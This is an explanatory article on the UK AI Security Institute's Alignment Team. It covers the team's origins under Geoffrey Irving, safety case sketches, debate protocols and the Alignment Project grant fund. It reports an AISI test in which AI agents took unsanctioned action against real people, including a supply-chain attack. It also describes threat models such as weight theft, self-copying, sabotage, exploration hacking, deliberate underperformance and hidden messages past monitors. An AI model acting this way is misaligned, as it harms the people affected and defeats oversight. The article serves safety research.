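# The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team: how it was formed and what became of it

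## Origins inside the AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2024

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests the most capable AI systems, often before companies release them, and studies how to reduce the risks they pose. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. Its Alignment Team studied how to make AI systems, including ones much stronger than any that exist, do what people intend. The team grew out of a group that AISI set up in 2024 under Geoffrey Irving, a machine learning researcher from Google DeepMind, to work out what a convincing argument that such a system is safe would have to contain. The team later ran an international grant fund, and in 2026 Irving and several of its members left to start a nonprofit.

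### Alignment, control and loss of control

Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as people intend, including when people cannot easily check the result. (Irving described it as "making the machines do what we want" in a 2024 *TIME* profile by Perrigo.) Most of the difficulty comes from results that are hard to check. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by rewarding answers that a person, or another model standing in for a person, judges to be good. A reviewer can tell whether a short program works by reading it, but nobody can do this in reasonable time for a huge codebase, so a model in training may earn its reward for work that only looks right. Researchers call methods that help the judge evaluate such work, often with AI assistance, scalable oversight.

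AI control covers measures meant to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is not aligned. For example, a company that lets a model work on its internal code might have a second model monitor the first, send anything suspicious to a human auditor, and block access to the most sensitive files. To test these measures, a red team tries to defeat them by running a stand-in for the misaligned model in a replica of the workplace and trying to get something harmful past the monitors. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* (2025) states that beyond some level of capability, the checking becomes too hard for human auditors without further scientific progress. The institute gave this as its reason for also working on alignment.

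Both lines of work aim to prevent loss of control, where people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) made loss of control one of four priorities for testing and listed abilities to look for, including deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to attempts to intervene. People still disagree about how likely any of this is. On launch day, the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* placed humanity losing control of AI completely at the "most unlikely but extreme" end of the range of risks.

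### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to build a team inside government that could assess the risks of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018, became its chair in June. He reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. When he arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the secretary of state, as Hogarth recalled a year later in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

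The institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and became the AI Safety Institute in November (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The Technology Secretary, Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that Sunak had announced the permanent institute on 26 October. The institute launched on 2 November, at the end of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the Taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. Policy officials in DSIT kept the Taskforce's other jobs, which were finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities.

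The institute is part of DSIT. In *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Irving said this means AISI answers to a secretary of state, adjusts to ministers' priorities, and has no formal insulation from politics.

The AI Safety Institute's (AISI's) founding paper assigned it both testing and foundational safety research, but testing came first. According to Hogarth's *Third progress report* (2024), the institute had 23 technical researchers on 5 February 2024 and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year (it had just over 30 by May). The researchers had begun testing companies' models before release, looking at misuse, effects on society, the ability to act autonomously, and the strength of built-in safeguards. None of this was alignment research, but Hogarth wrote that AISI wanted to "look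 beyond evaluations" in the coming months, and the same report named the person who would lead much of that work.

### Irving's career and recruitment

In February 2024, Hogarth announced that Geoffrey Irving was joining as Research Director. He recalled with evident pleasure that when he and Rajkumar were first hiring in July 2023, a potential recruit had told them that they might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving.

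Irving worked in computational physics and geometry before moving to machine learning, and spent time at Pixar and Weta Digital. At Google Brain he co-led a group that trained neural networks to prove theorems. He moved to OpenAI in 2017 and led its Reflection Team, which worked on aligning language models and on the safety of future, more general systems. At DeepMind he led the Scalable Alignment Team, which, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, also worked on both long-term safety and the safety of language models in particular.

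The idea most closely associated with Irving is debate, a proposal for scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy, because an honest debater can point to the exact step where a false argument fails. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, Irving described early experiments at OpenAI in which Beth Barnes, whom he had hired, had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes kept finding and fixing flaws in the rules until she reached one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so long and tangled that neither side could locate the error, then challenging the honest debater to point it out.

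A second experience, at DeepMind, left Irving wary of assuming that good behaviour carries over from one setting to another. Around 2022 his colleagues trained a model named Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist statements, and it did fairly well. When they then trained it to write poems as well, it still answered factual questions politely but readily wrote vile racist poems. Present models generalise much better than Sparrow did, as Irving's interviewer pointed out. Irving accepted that generalisation may improve with capability, but thought it unwise to rely on this for systems more capable than people, since nobody has data on how those behave.

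Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at AISI in April 2024. He had come to think that technical safety work was moving too slowly and that governments could help developers coordinate. His role was not defined in advance. AISI's technical work was then mostly testing, and in *Why I joined AISI* he recalled asking, while still deciding whether to join, what he would do there if others were already handling the tests. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard.

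AISI has not published the date of his promotion to Chief Scientist. Its May 2024 progress report lists him as one of three Research Directors. The introduction to *Why I joined AISI*, an essay from later that year, calls him Chief Scientist and uses the name the institute had until February 2025, so he was most likely promoted between May 2024 and February 2025.

### Arguing for the safety of models that did not yet exist

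Irving soon spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases to show that a system is safe enough to operate. AISI took its definition from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to be sound, convincing and easy to follow, and it has to show that the system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence such as test results, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

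In 2024, testers could argue that a model was unable to cause a severe harm, such as escaping human control for good, because they had tried hard to draw out the necessary abilities and failed. AISI's researchers call this an "inability" argument. It applies whatever the model might be inclined to do, but it holds only as long as the model keeps failing the tests. Once a model passes, the test shows that it could do harm, but not whether it would or whether anything would stop it. A strong enough model might also underperform on purpose, in which case even a failed test proves little. *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) concluded that much more capable models may need other kinds of argument and evidence.

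Nobody knew how to write those arguments in full, and AISI said so. What it proposed was to write sketches: incomplete safety cases for future systems, detailed enough to show which claims had support and which did not. One that it later summarised in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) gives an idea of the method. It imagines an AI company that wants to use a language model agent internally and must show that the agent will not leak sensitive data. The evidence is an exercise in which a red team tries to make the agent leak. For the result to count, three further claims have to be true:

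- The red team got out of the model as much skill at stealing data as the model really has.
- The control measures work at least as well in real use as they did in the exercise.
- The developer leaves a margin for error when it extrapolates from test performance to the probability of a leak.

Each of these can fail separately. The first fails if the red team is weak or the model performs below its ability, and a clean result then means nothing. AISI made the same point in general terms in its 2024 programme, saying that a failed attack is evidence only if there is good reason to trust the attackers' skill and incentives.

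The programme listed several objections to starting so early. One was that AI progress might level off before severe risks arose, which would make the work pointless. AISI answered that, given the uncertainty, it made sense to prepare for both outcomes. Another was that writing a sketch for a system nobody had built meant guessing at the details. AISI conceded that this made a sketch less widely applicable, but thought a detailed argument was easier to check for flaws than a vague one. This seems right, though it also means that a sketch is useful almost entirely for the flaws it exposes. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledged that researchers could not yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, and did not even know how best to word its top-level claim.

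Developers already had some interest in safety cases. Anthropic's safety policy mentioned "affirmative cases" for a future class of models, and one level of protection in Google DeepMind's policy called for a safety case tested by a red team, but neither policy contained a worked-out method.

### The Safety Case Team and its division

AISI started a Safety Case Team shortly after Irving arrived. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he estimates that he initially devoted roughly 80 per cent of his technical advising to safety cases and the rest to topics ranging from the statistics of testing to forecasts of AI progress. The team first advertised for machine learning scientists to work on the structure and detail of safety case sketches.

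AISI did much of the work through partners. In 2024 it was collaborating with two frontier AI companies, which it did not name, and with several outside groups. Apollo Research worked on tests that examine a model's internals, and Redwood Research worked on AI control. The Centre for the Governance of AI studied what kinds of evidence a safety case could use. Its paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, explained how companies and regulators might use safety cases. Marie Buhl, the paper's first author, was soon also writing about them at AISI with Irving, Benjamin Hilton and Tomek Korbak. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, linked safety cases to the safety commitments that AI companies had made to governments.

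AISI then split the team into several. Irving's explanation, in *Reflections on AISI*, is that the work of oversight changes as one moves from risks that are already here to risks that have yet to appear. People already try to get chatbots to help with biological weapons. Companies have deployed safeguards against it and broadly agree on what they are defending against, so AISI can simply attack the safeguards and report what breaks. With loss of control there is wide disagreement about whether the threat is plausible and what form it would take. When AISI began its research on AI control, no developer had any such measures in place to attack. Its researchers had to simulate the defences in red-team and blue-team games and then try to defeat them. (OpenAI and Anthropic have since put control monitors into use.)

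Irving writes that alignment is "subtler still" but doesn't explain why. The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team* (2025) gives one reason, which is that experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence about much stronger ones, so the work has to rely partly on theory. That requires mathematicians and complexity theorists more than people who are good at breaking systems, and one team would probably struggle to do both kinds of work.

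AISI has published no date for the split or for the founding of the Alignment Team. The 2024 programme recruited for work on safety case sketches and did not mention an alignment team. On 11 March 2025, less than a month after changing its name, the institute advertised for research scientists and engineers on its "Control and Alignment teams". It advertised separately for a "Research Manager, Alignment" on 27 May. The split most likely happened between the middle of 2024 and early March 2025, although the team may have existed internally for some time before the institute advertised for it.

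Irving does not list the teams that came out of the old team, but the Alignment Team fairly clearly did. The forum profile of Benjamin Hilton, first author of the safety cases paper, lists Hilton as Head of Alignment. In May 2025 the Control team and the Alignment Team were both still writing safety case sketches to find the claims that nobody could yet support.

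## The 2025 renaming and the place of alignment in a security institute

The UK government founded the institute in November 2023 with three functions: to test advanced AI systems, to "drive foundational AI safety research", and to help companies, governments, researchers and the public share information about AI risks. Of these, only foundational research could include alignment. The government included such research because it thought that tests might have fundamental limits as a way of assessing risk, and that governing AI takes more than assessing risk.

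The government expected AISI to build tools for governance, such as ways to check training data for bias, and to improve the science of testing. AISI would also "conduct and support fundamental AI safety research" where other organisations were neglecting a promising direction. Alignment fits that description well, though the government's own examples were mostly other things, such as making personalised assistants less likely to trap users in filter bubbles. The AI Safety Institute later described the purpose of the same functions as "fundamentally safer AI development", which its own staff and outside researchers would pursue. The founding mandate therefore allowed alignment research, and even grants for it, but required neither. It also covered both safety and security.

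### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on issues such as AI-generated images of child abuse. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security agencies.

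The timing suggested a possible political explanation. Axios had reported the plan before the speech, alongside the Trump administration's move away from safety as a goal. Earlier that week, Vice President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Kyle's statement to Axios, which called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress", was somewhat similar in tone.

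The press release lists only risks in which a person uses AI to do harm, and does not mention loss of control, by name or otherwise. Kyle came closer to the idea ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He wrote that it had raised the possibility of risks coming "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country could not afford to ignore them. Kyle (2025) repeated the warning in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, and added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". He did not use the words "loss of control" in either document, but that is very likely what he meant.

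### Three readings of the change

In the *Fortune* article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote that AISI had stopped watching for harms to society and no longer seemed focused on the potential for AI "running amok". He thought Britain was moving closer to Washington's position, noting that it had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Meyer that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority.

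The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, worried about defence instead. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the military use of frontier models. These models have security vulnerabilities, and adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf feared that superficial checks in the name of security would clear them for use too early, and called for evaluation independent of any partnership with industry.

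Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

Kyle's claim does not hold for bias. In 2023 the government had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among what AISI would probably test for, so excluding bias changed the mandate, regardless of what the researchers had actually been working on. Kyle told Onwurah that other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

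Khlaaf's criticism is harder to settle. Kyle wrote in his letter that the work with the defence laboratory was already under way and that it assessed scientific capabilities of advanced AI that could be used for harm. That is quite different from approving models for the battlefield. But AISI clearly did not have the independence from industry that Khlaaf wanted. The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and only three months earlier AISI had tested one of Anthropic's models before its release.

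On 11 March, 25 days after the speech, the AI Security Institute advertised for researchers in three teams. One worked on safeguards against misuse. The other two, Control and Alignment, existed "to counter loss of control", a risk that the press release had left out.

The post also said that an alignment method would have to solve the problem of scalable oversight and deal with the errors that remain after training. A model that gets one answer in a thousand wrong may be tolerable if the mistakes are random, but not if they cluster in the few cases where a mistake would let it escape supervision. AISI hoped that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could help rule this out. People would probably also need AI assistants to help them supervise other AI systems, so researchers would have to make sure that the assistants were performing as well as they could.

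On 6 May AISI published a research agenda for the whole institute. It named six areas of risk, including "autonomous systems", which covered AI taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. AISI had built a set of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model had to smuggle out a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job, without another model noticing. AISI also planned to study whether models could preserve themselves or get around controls, and whether they were inclined to do so.

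The agenda's section on solutions covered safeguards, control and alignment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said the alignment work would begin with honesty and would cover systems up to and beyond human level. A dishonest system could hide the information people needed to judge whether it was safe. If a system were honest, it could help with the rest of alignment research without secretly sabotaging it, although AISI noted that it might still make mistakes.

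Meyer's doubt about loss of control turned out to be mistaken, though it was reasonable when he wrote. He also said too soon that AISI had given up on harms to society. The May agenda included research on manipulation by AI and a new programme on risks such as overreliance and disruption to jobs, though bias was not among its examples. Neither the March post nor the agenda gave a budget or headcount for each team, so they show that alignment had a recognised place in the renamed institute but not how large it was. The work grew out of the safety case research of 2024 and would probably have gone ahead under either name.

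### Why alignment might count as security work

A security body normally defends against spies, criminals and hostile states. The case for including alignment starts from the point that an AI system can cause harm without a person directing it. If an AI agent copies a company's secret files to an outside server, the secrets have leaked whether a spy instructed the agent or it acted by itself. AISI's Control team chose to study four acts that a misaligned model might attempt inside an AI company: stealing model weights, stealing secrets, setting up unauthorised copies of itself, and sabotaging safety research. Security officers would recognise most of these as things a disloyal employee might do.

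In 2025 this was still largely hypothetical. The next year, during a routine AISI test of hacking ability, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without anyone's approval, according to a summary in *Updates on AISI's work*. In October 2026 the institute published an investigation into why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust. AISI classed the episode as an alignment failure. It makes it hard to maintain that only people can be the attackers, though it does not prove that a model would try to escape human control for good.

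Safeguards against misuse stop users from getting dangerous help, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out that nobody had designed them to withstand a model deliberately working against them. AI control is meant for this situation, but AISI expected it to become unreliable as models got stronger. In its May 2025 agenda, AISI described the control measures then in use at AI companies as minimal, though arguably good enough for the models of the time. If monitoring cannot reliably stop a system from doing harm, safety depends on the system not trying to do harm, which is the aim of alignment.

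The argument depends mostly on this step, which is a forecast. Someone who expects monitoring to improve as fast as the models do could accept all the earlier steps and still think a security institute should spend its money on control rather than alignment. AISI in effect chose to do both.

One argument for government research on alignment is that companies underinvest in it. The founding paper restricted AISI to work that universities and companies could not or would not take forward. The AI Security Institute later set a similar test for choosing its projects, favouring solutions that a government-backed research body was best placed to deliver. Neither document included a measure of how much companies were spending on alignment, and several companies had alignment teams (Geoffrey Irving had led two). The argument is therefore more convincing for particular lines of research than for alignment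 as a whole, and it is most plausible for slow theoretical work that may never improve a product.

In his 2024 essay on joining AISI, Irving gave a reason to expect such gaps. He wrote that most people at AI companies mean well, but the market constantly pushes them to put speed ahead of caution. He added that every existing approach to safety still had important milestones to reach before anyone could confidently rely on it, and that researchers had known about many of the problems for years. He was also uneasy about working on safety inside a company, since the same work tends to speed up AI progress overall. He thought the benefits often outweighed this drawback, but he was relieved not to have to face the question every day.

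Irving mainly wanted government to help companies coordinate. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, whereas a government can make the risks public and help several companies act together. He argued that racing was "not inevitable", and that it is much easier to avoid risky actions when there are plenty of safe and useful ones to choose from. This last point best connects his case for government with his case for alignment research, because companies cannot agree to use a safe training method that nobody has invented.

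### Objections

AI companies have their newest models before anyone else and can train, modify and look inside them at will, so it is fair to ask what an outside institute can add. AISI could point to its own privileged access, which had let it test early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, but that access depended on the companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

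A better reply is that alignment research depends less on access than testing does. Researchers can prove a theorem about training without an unreleased model, and AISI's Control team studied its methods in replicas of company codebases. But the objection still applies when researchers want to know whether a theorem describes real systems. In its May 2025 agenda, AISI acknowledged that it would need experimental results before anyone could rely on its safety arguments.

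Urgent matters may also crowd out distant ones. A minister who has to answer for fraud and cyber-attacks this month will find it hard to defend mathematicians working on systems that do not yet exist. The Munich press release, with its list of crimes, is an example of this pressure. So is the advice of Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder. (AISI had by then been running its Alignment Project, a grant fund for alignment research, for more than a year.) However, Kyle wrote that the country had to prepare for tomorrow's security risks as well as today's, and the May agenda turned this into a research programme, though the agenda does not bind the next minister.

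The institute also cannot make anyone use its findings. The government said from the beginning that AISI was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions, and would not certify any system as safe. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that it has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only new legislation could change this. AISI planned to inform governments, develop international standards and work with the companies as a technical partner, all of which rely on persuasion.

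This may matter little for alignment research at first, since a company would presumably be glad to adopt a method that made its models more honest without adding expense or delay. But if a method is expensive or slows development, the market pressure that Irving gave as a reason for government to fund the research might also keep companies from using the results. His answer was coordination, which an institute without powers can only encourage.

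### The mandate in late 2026

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still listed "safeguards, alignment, and control" as the solutions it was advancing, with over 100 technical staff across the institute. The institute's most prominent new task was to help write standards. In September the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, committed Britain to work towards principles for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with suitable transparency. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, warned that AI progress had outpaced several risk management practices and that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. The institute wanted to work with the companies on better practices, which might later become formal standards, but was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

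On 29 November AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham. The next day he read two passages from de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, to a committee of senior MPs. Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the exchange. The directors wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought that if development continued as it was, AI might advance beyond people's ability to supervise and restrain it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. AISI had already written in March 2025 that the gap between capabilities and protections was growing fast. The directors added a mechanism that might make it grow faster still, and this time the warning went to the Prime Minister, who made it public.

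Burnham told the committee that humans must remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The first is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The second is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth is that the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. The first principle describes both alignment and control in plain language. The government had mentioned neither when it announced the institute's new name less than two years earlier.

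Burnham asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered AI companies and other countries its help in evaluating models. The Budget had just put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. His announcement contained no new task or money specifically for research into how to make AI do what people want.

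## How the team turned alignment proposals into research problems and grants

The Alignment Team published its own agenda on 7 May 2025, a day after the institute-wide one. In it, the AI Security Institute stated that no known technical safeguard would stay reliable once AI systems passed human-level general ability. The team wanted to break alignment into smaller problems, state them in terms that experts in other fields would recognise, and fund those experts to solve them.

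### From a proposal to a list of problems

The team starts with a proposal for aligning an advanced AI system, writes a safety case sketch for it, and restates each claim that lacks evidence as a problem in an established field. For example, a claim that depends on how much computing power an honest system needs to expose a dishonest one becomes a problem in complexity theory, the study of how much computation different tasks require, while one that depends on how people misjudge evidence becomes a problem in cognitive science. A specialist can then work on the problem without mastering the rest of the safety case.

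The team thought alignment research suffered from poor coordination. A method needs a theoretical reason to work, experiments showing that the theory fits real models, and engineering that makes it efficient enough to use. Researchers often cannot tell which missing piece matters most, so they choose problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect the others. A sketch shows how the pieces depend on one another. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk from two weeks before the agenda, Pfau (2025) stressed that different people could therefore work on the pieces in parallel. The team estimated that the problems on its list and similar ones could occupy ten times as many theorists as then worked on alignment.

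*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for having little in common with engineering safety cases beyond the name. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas the alignment versions mostly justify a system after its developers have built it. This is a fair warning to a company that plans to write its safety case just before a release. It applies less to AISI's sketches, which the team wrote years ahead to decide what research to do.

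### Why honesty and asymptotic guarantees came first

The team expected honesty to be easier to work on than other parts of alignment, and more useful early on. Researchers can define it fairly precisely and, in some cases, check it. Other groups, including the Alignment Research Center and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI project, were also aiming at something close to it.

The team wanted to use an asymptotic guarantee to show that a system is honest. Such a guarantee is a proof that a training process yields a stated property given enough good data, training time and model capacity. It was a compromise between relying on experiments alone and fully verifying a neural network mathematically, which was probably out of reach. The guarantee covers only the ideal end point of training, so the team would also need evidence that real training gets close to it.

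### The debate sketch

The team's first full example, which appeared on 8 May, used debate, Irving's proposal for scalable oversight. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with an AI system that writes a code change too large for anyone to review. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing through it, the second disputes one step, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a library is installed. A person can check that quickly and reward the system that was right.

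Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagined a company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate. It then runs the agent in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, receives something like a research paper, and resets the data centre. The company would have to defend four claims:

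1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers almost all the time.
3. The error rate stays low once the system is in use.
4. The errors that remain cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. A debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to rule this out, but one of their ideas was to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably already playing as well as it could.

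For the second claim, they imagined a debate in which the systems explore every possible argument and a human judge rules on every branch. That debate would be too large to run, so a real debate follows a single path and has to reach the same answer. This requires judges with no consistent bias. Random mistakes would average out over training, but a bias that a debater could exploit would not.

The company would support the third claim by continuing to debate the agent's work and retrain the agent during use. The fourth claim depends on the closed data centre, and the authors cautiously assumed that every remaining error would be as harmful as possible. Both claims fail where a few bad actions could cause a catastrophe, because retraining would come too late.

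Buhl and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet make a strong case for safety this way, and they left the evidence for some claims blank. UK AISI later turned several of the gaps into problems for outside researchers. It asked complexity theorists to find a debate protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking, and another that stops a debater from exploiting human bias.

### One gap: obfuscated arguments

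The second claim also fails if a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw nobody can find, the problem Beth Barnes had run into at OpenAI. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none contains a factor. Its opponent knows the argument is false somewhere, but would have to factor the number to say where.

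In prover-estimator debate, which the team announced on 17 June 2025, the opponent no longer has to do this task. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to give a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim to examine further, and this repeats until a human judges the last one. At each stage, the prover earns a reward if it correctly states whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, and the reward grows with the size of the estimator's error.

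Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can identify which one. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover cannot reliably point to a mistake in these estimates, so it gains almost nothing from the trick.

The proof depends on how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. An argument is "ρ-stable" if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof of 100 steps where every step must hold, ρ is 100.

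For a debate that goes d levels deep, the theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable, honesty earns it an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** Against any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error. This estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's.

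A prover that answers half the questions correctly can therefore earn only about half of what an honest prover is guaranteed to earn. The result holds on average, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question.

The biggest restriction is that a true argument must be stable to succeed. False arguments still fail on average without stability, but the protocol also rejects true arguments that are too delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in the proof-checking language Lean and keep debate for questions with many pieces of uncertain evidence. Training may also need many debates before it gets a useful signal. The number grows roughly as ρᵈ, which is about a thousand for the drug example at five levels. The proved bound on the estimator's work also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per level.

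An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three complexity theorists in the United States, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error and joined the July 2026 revision as co-authors. The agenda was meant to attract this kind of outside help, though other funders supported Li and Xun.

The theorem also leaves open whether ordinary training would find the honest strategy. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested this with small language models, starting at one billion parameters, on questions about long reading passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training works. They deny that the models' size fully explains it, but a test on such small models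 can't really settle that. They also trained the estimator directly on correct answers supplied by a stronger model. Such answers would not be available for the questions debate is meant for. Still, the failure concerns the part of the sketch's first claim that lacked evidence.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can stay honest and do their assigned task and still pass on unwanted information through the transcript. The team had listed a related problem, which it called unexploitable search. When a request has many good answers, a model could choose among them for a hidden purpose.

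### The Alignment Project

The team had said from the start that it would fund other people's research. On 30 July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* presented the project as an international effort. The other public backers were Canada's AI safety institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and two British funding agencies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund also joined.

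The sum was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at about $20 million, and estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. ARIA's own Safeguarded AI programme was bigger, at £59 million.

Grants typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors could back commercial projects. The Alignment Project covered AI control as well as alignment, and arranged its questions by discipline so that newcomers could find those in their own field. Many of the questions were about debate. AISI said this was because its staff had been working on debate, not because it judged debate to matter most. AISI also held an alignment conference in London that autumn to bring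 together newcomers and experienced researchers.

Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant worked for four weeks with a "research sponsor", who helped improve the proposal. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed it. The Alignment Team could keep advising the researchers during their projects.

AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months and that projects in the wider fund last six to 24 months, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). One applicant complained that starting within two weeks of a decision left no time to hire anyone.

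### The first round

Applications closed on 10 September 2025. On 27 November, Irving (2025) wrote on Bluesky that he and the team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries and found about 100 of them very promising. The team was £13 million to £17 million short of the funding it needed.

AISI had planned to announce its decisions in November but did so on 20 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India. By then, new backers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute, had helped raise another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported that applicants came from 466 institutions, and that 101 proposals were shortlisted and 60 were funded. About 7.5 per cent of applicants succeeded, and the winners were in eight countries.

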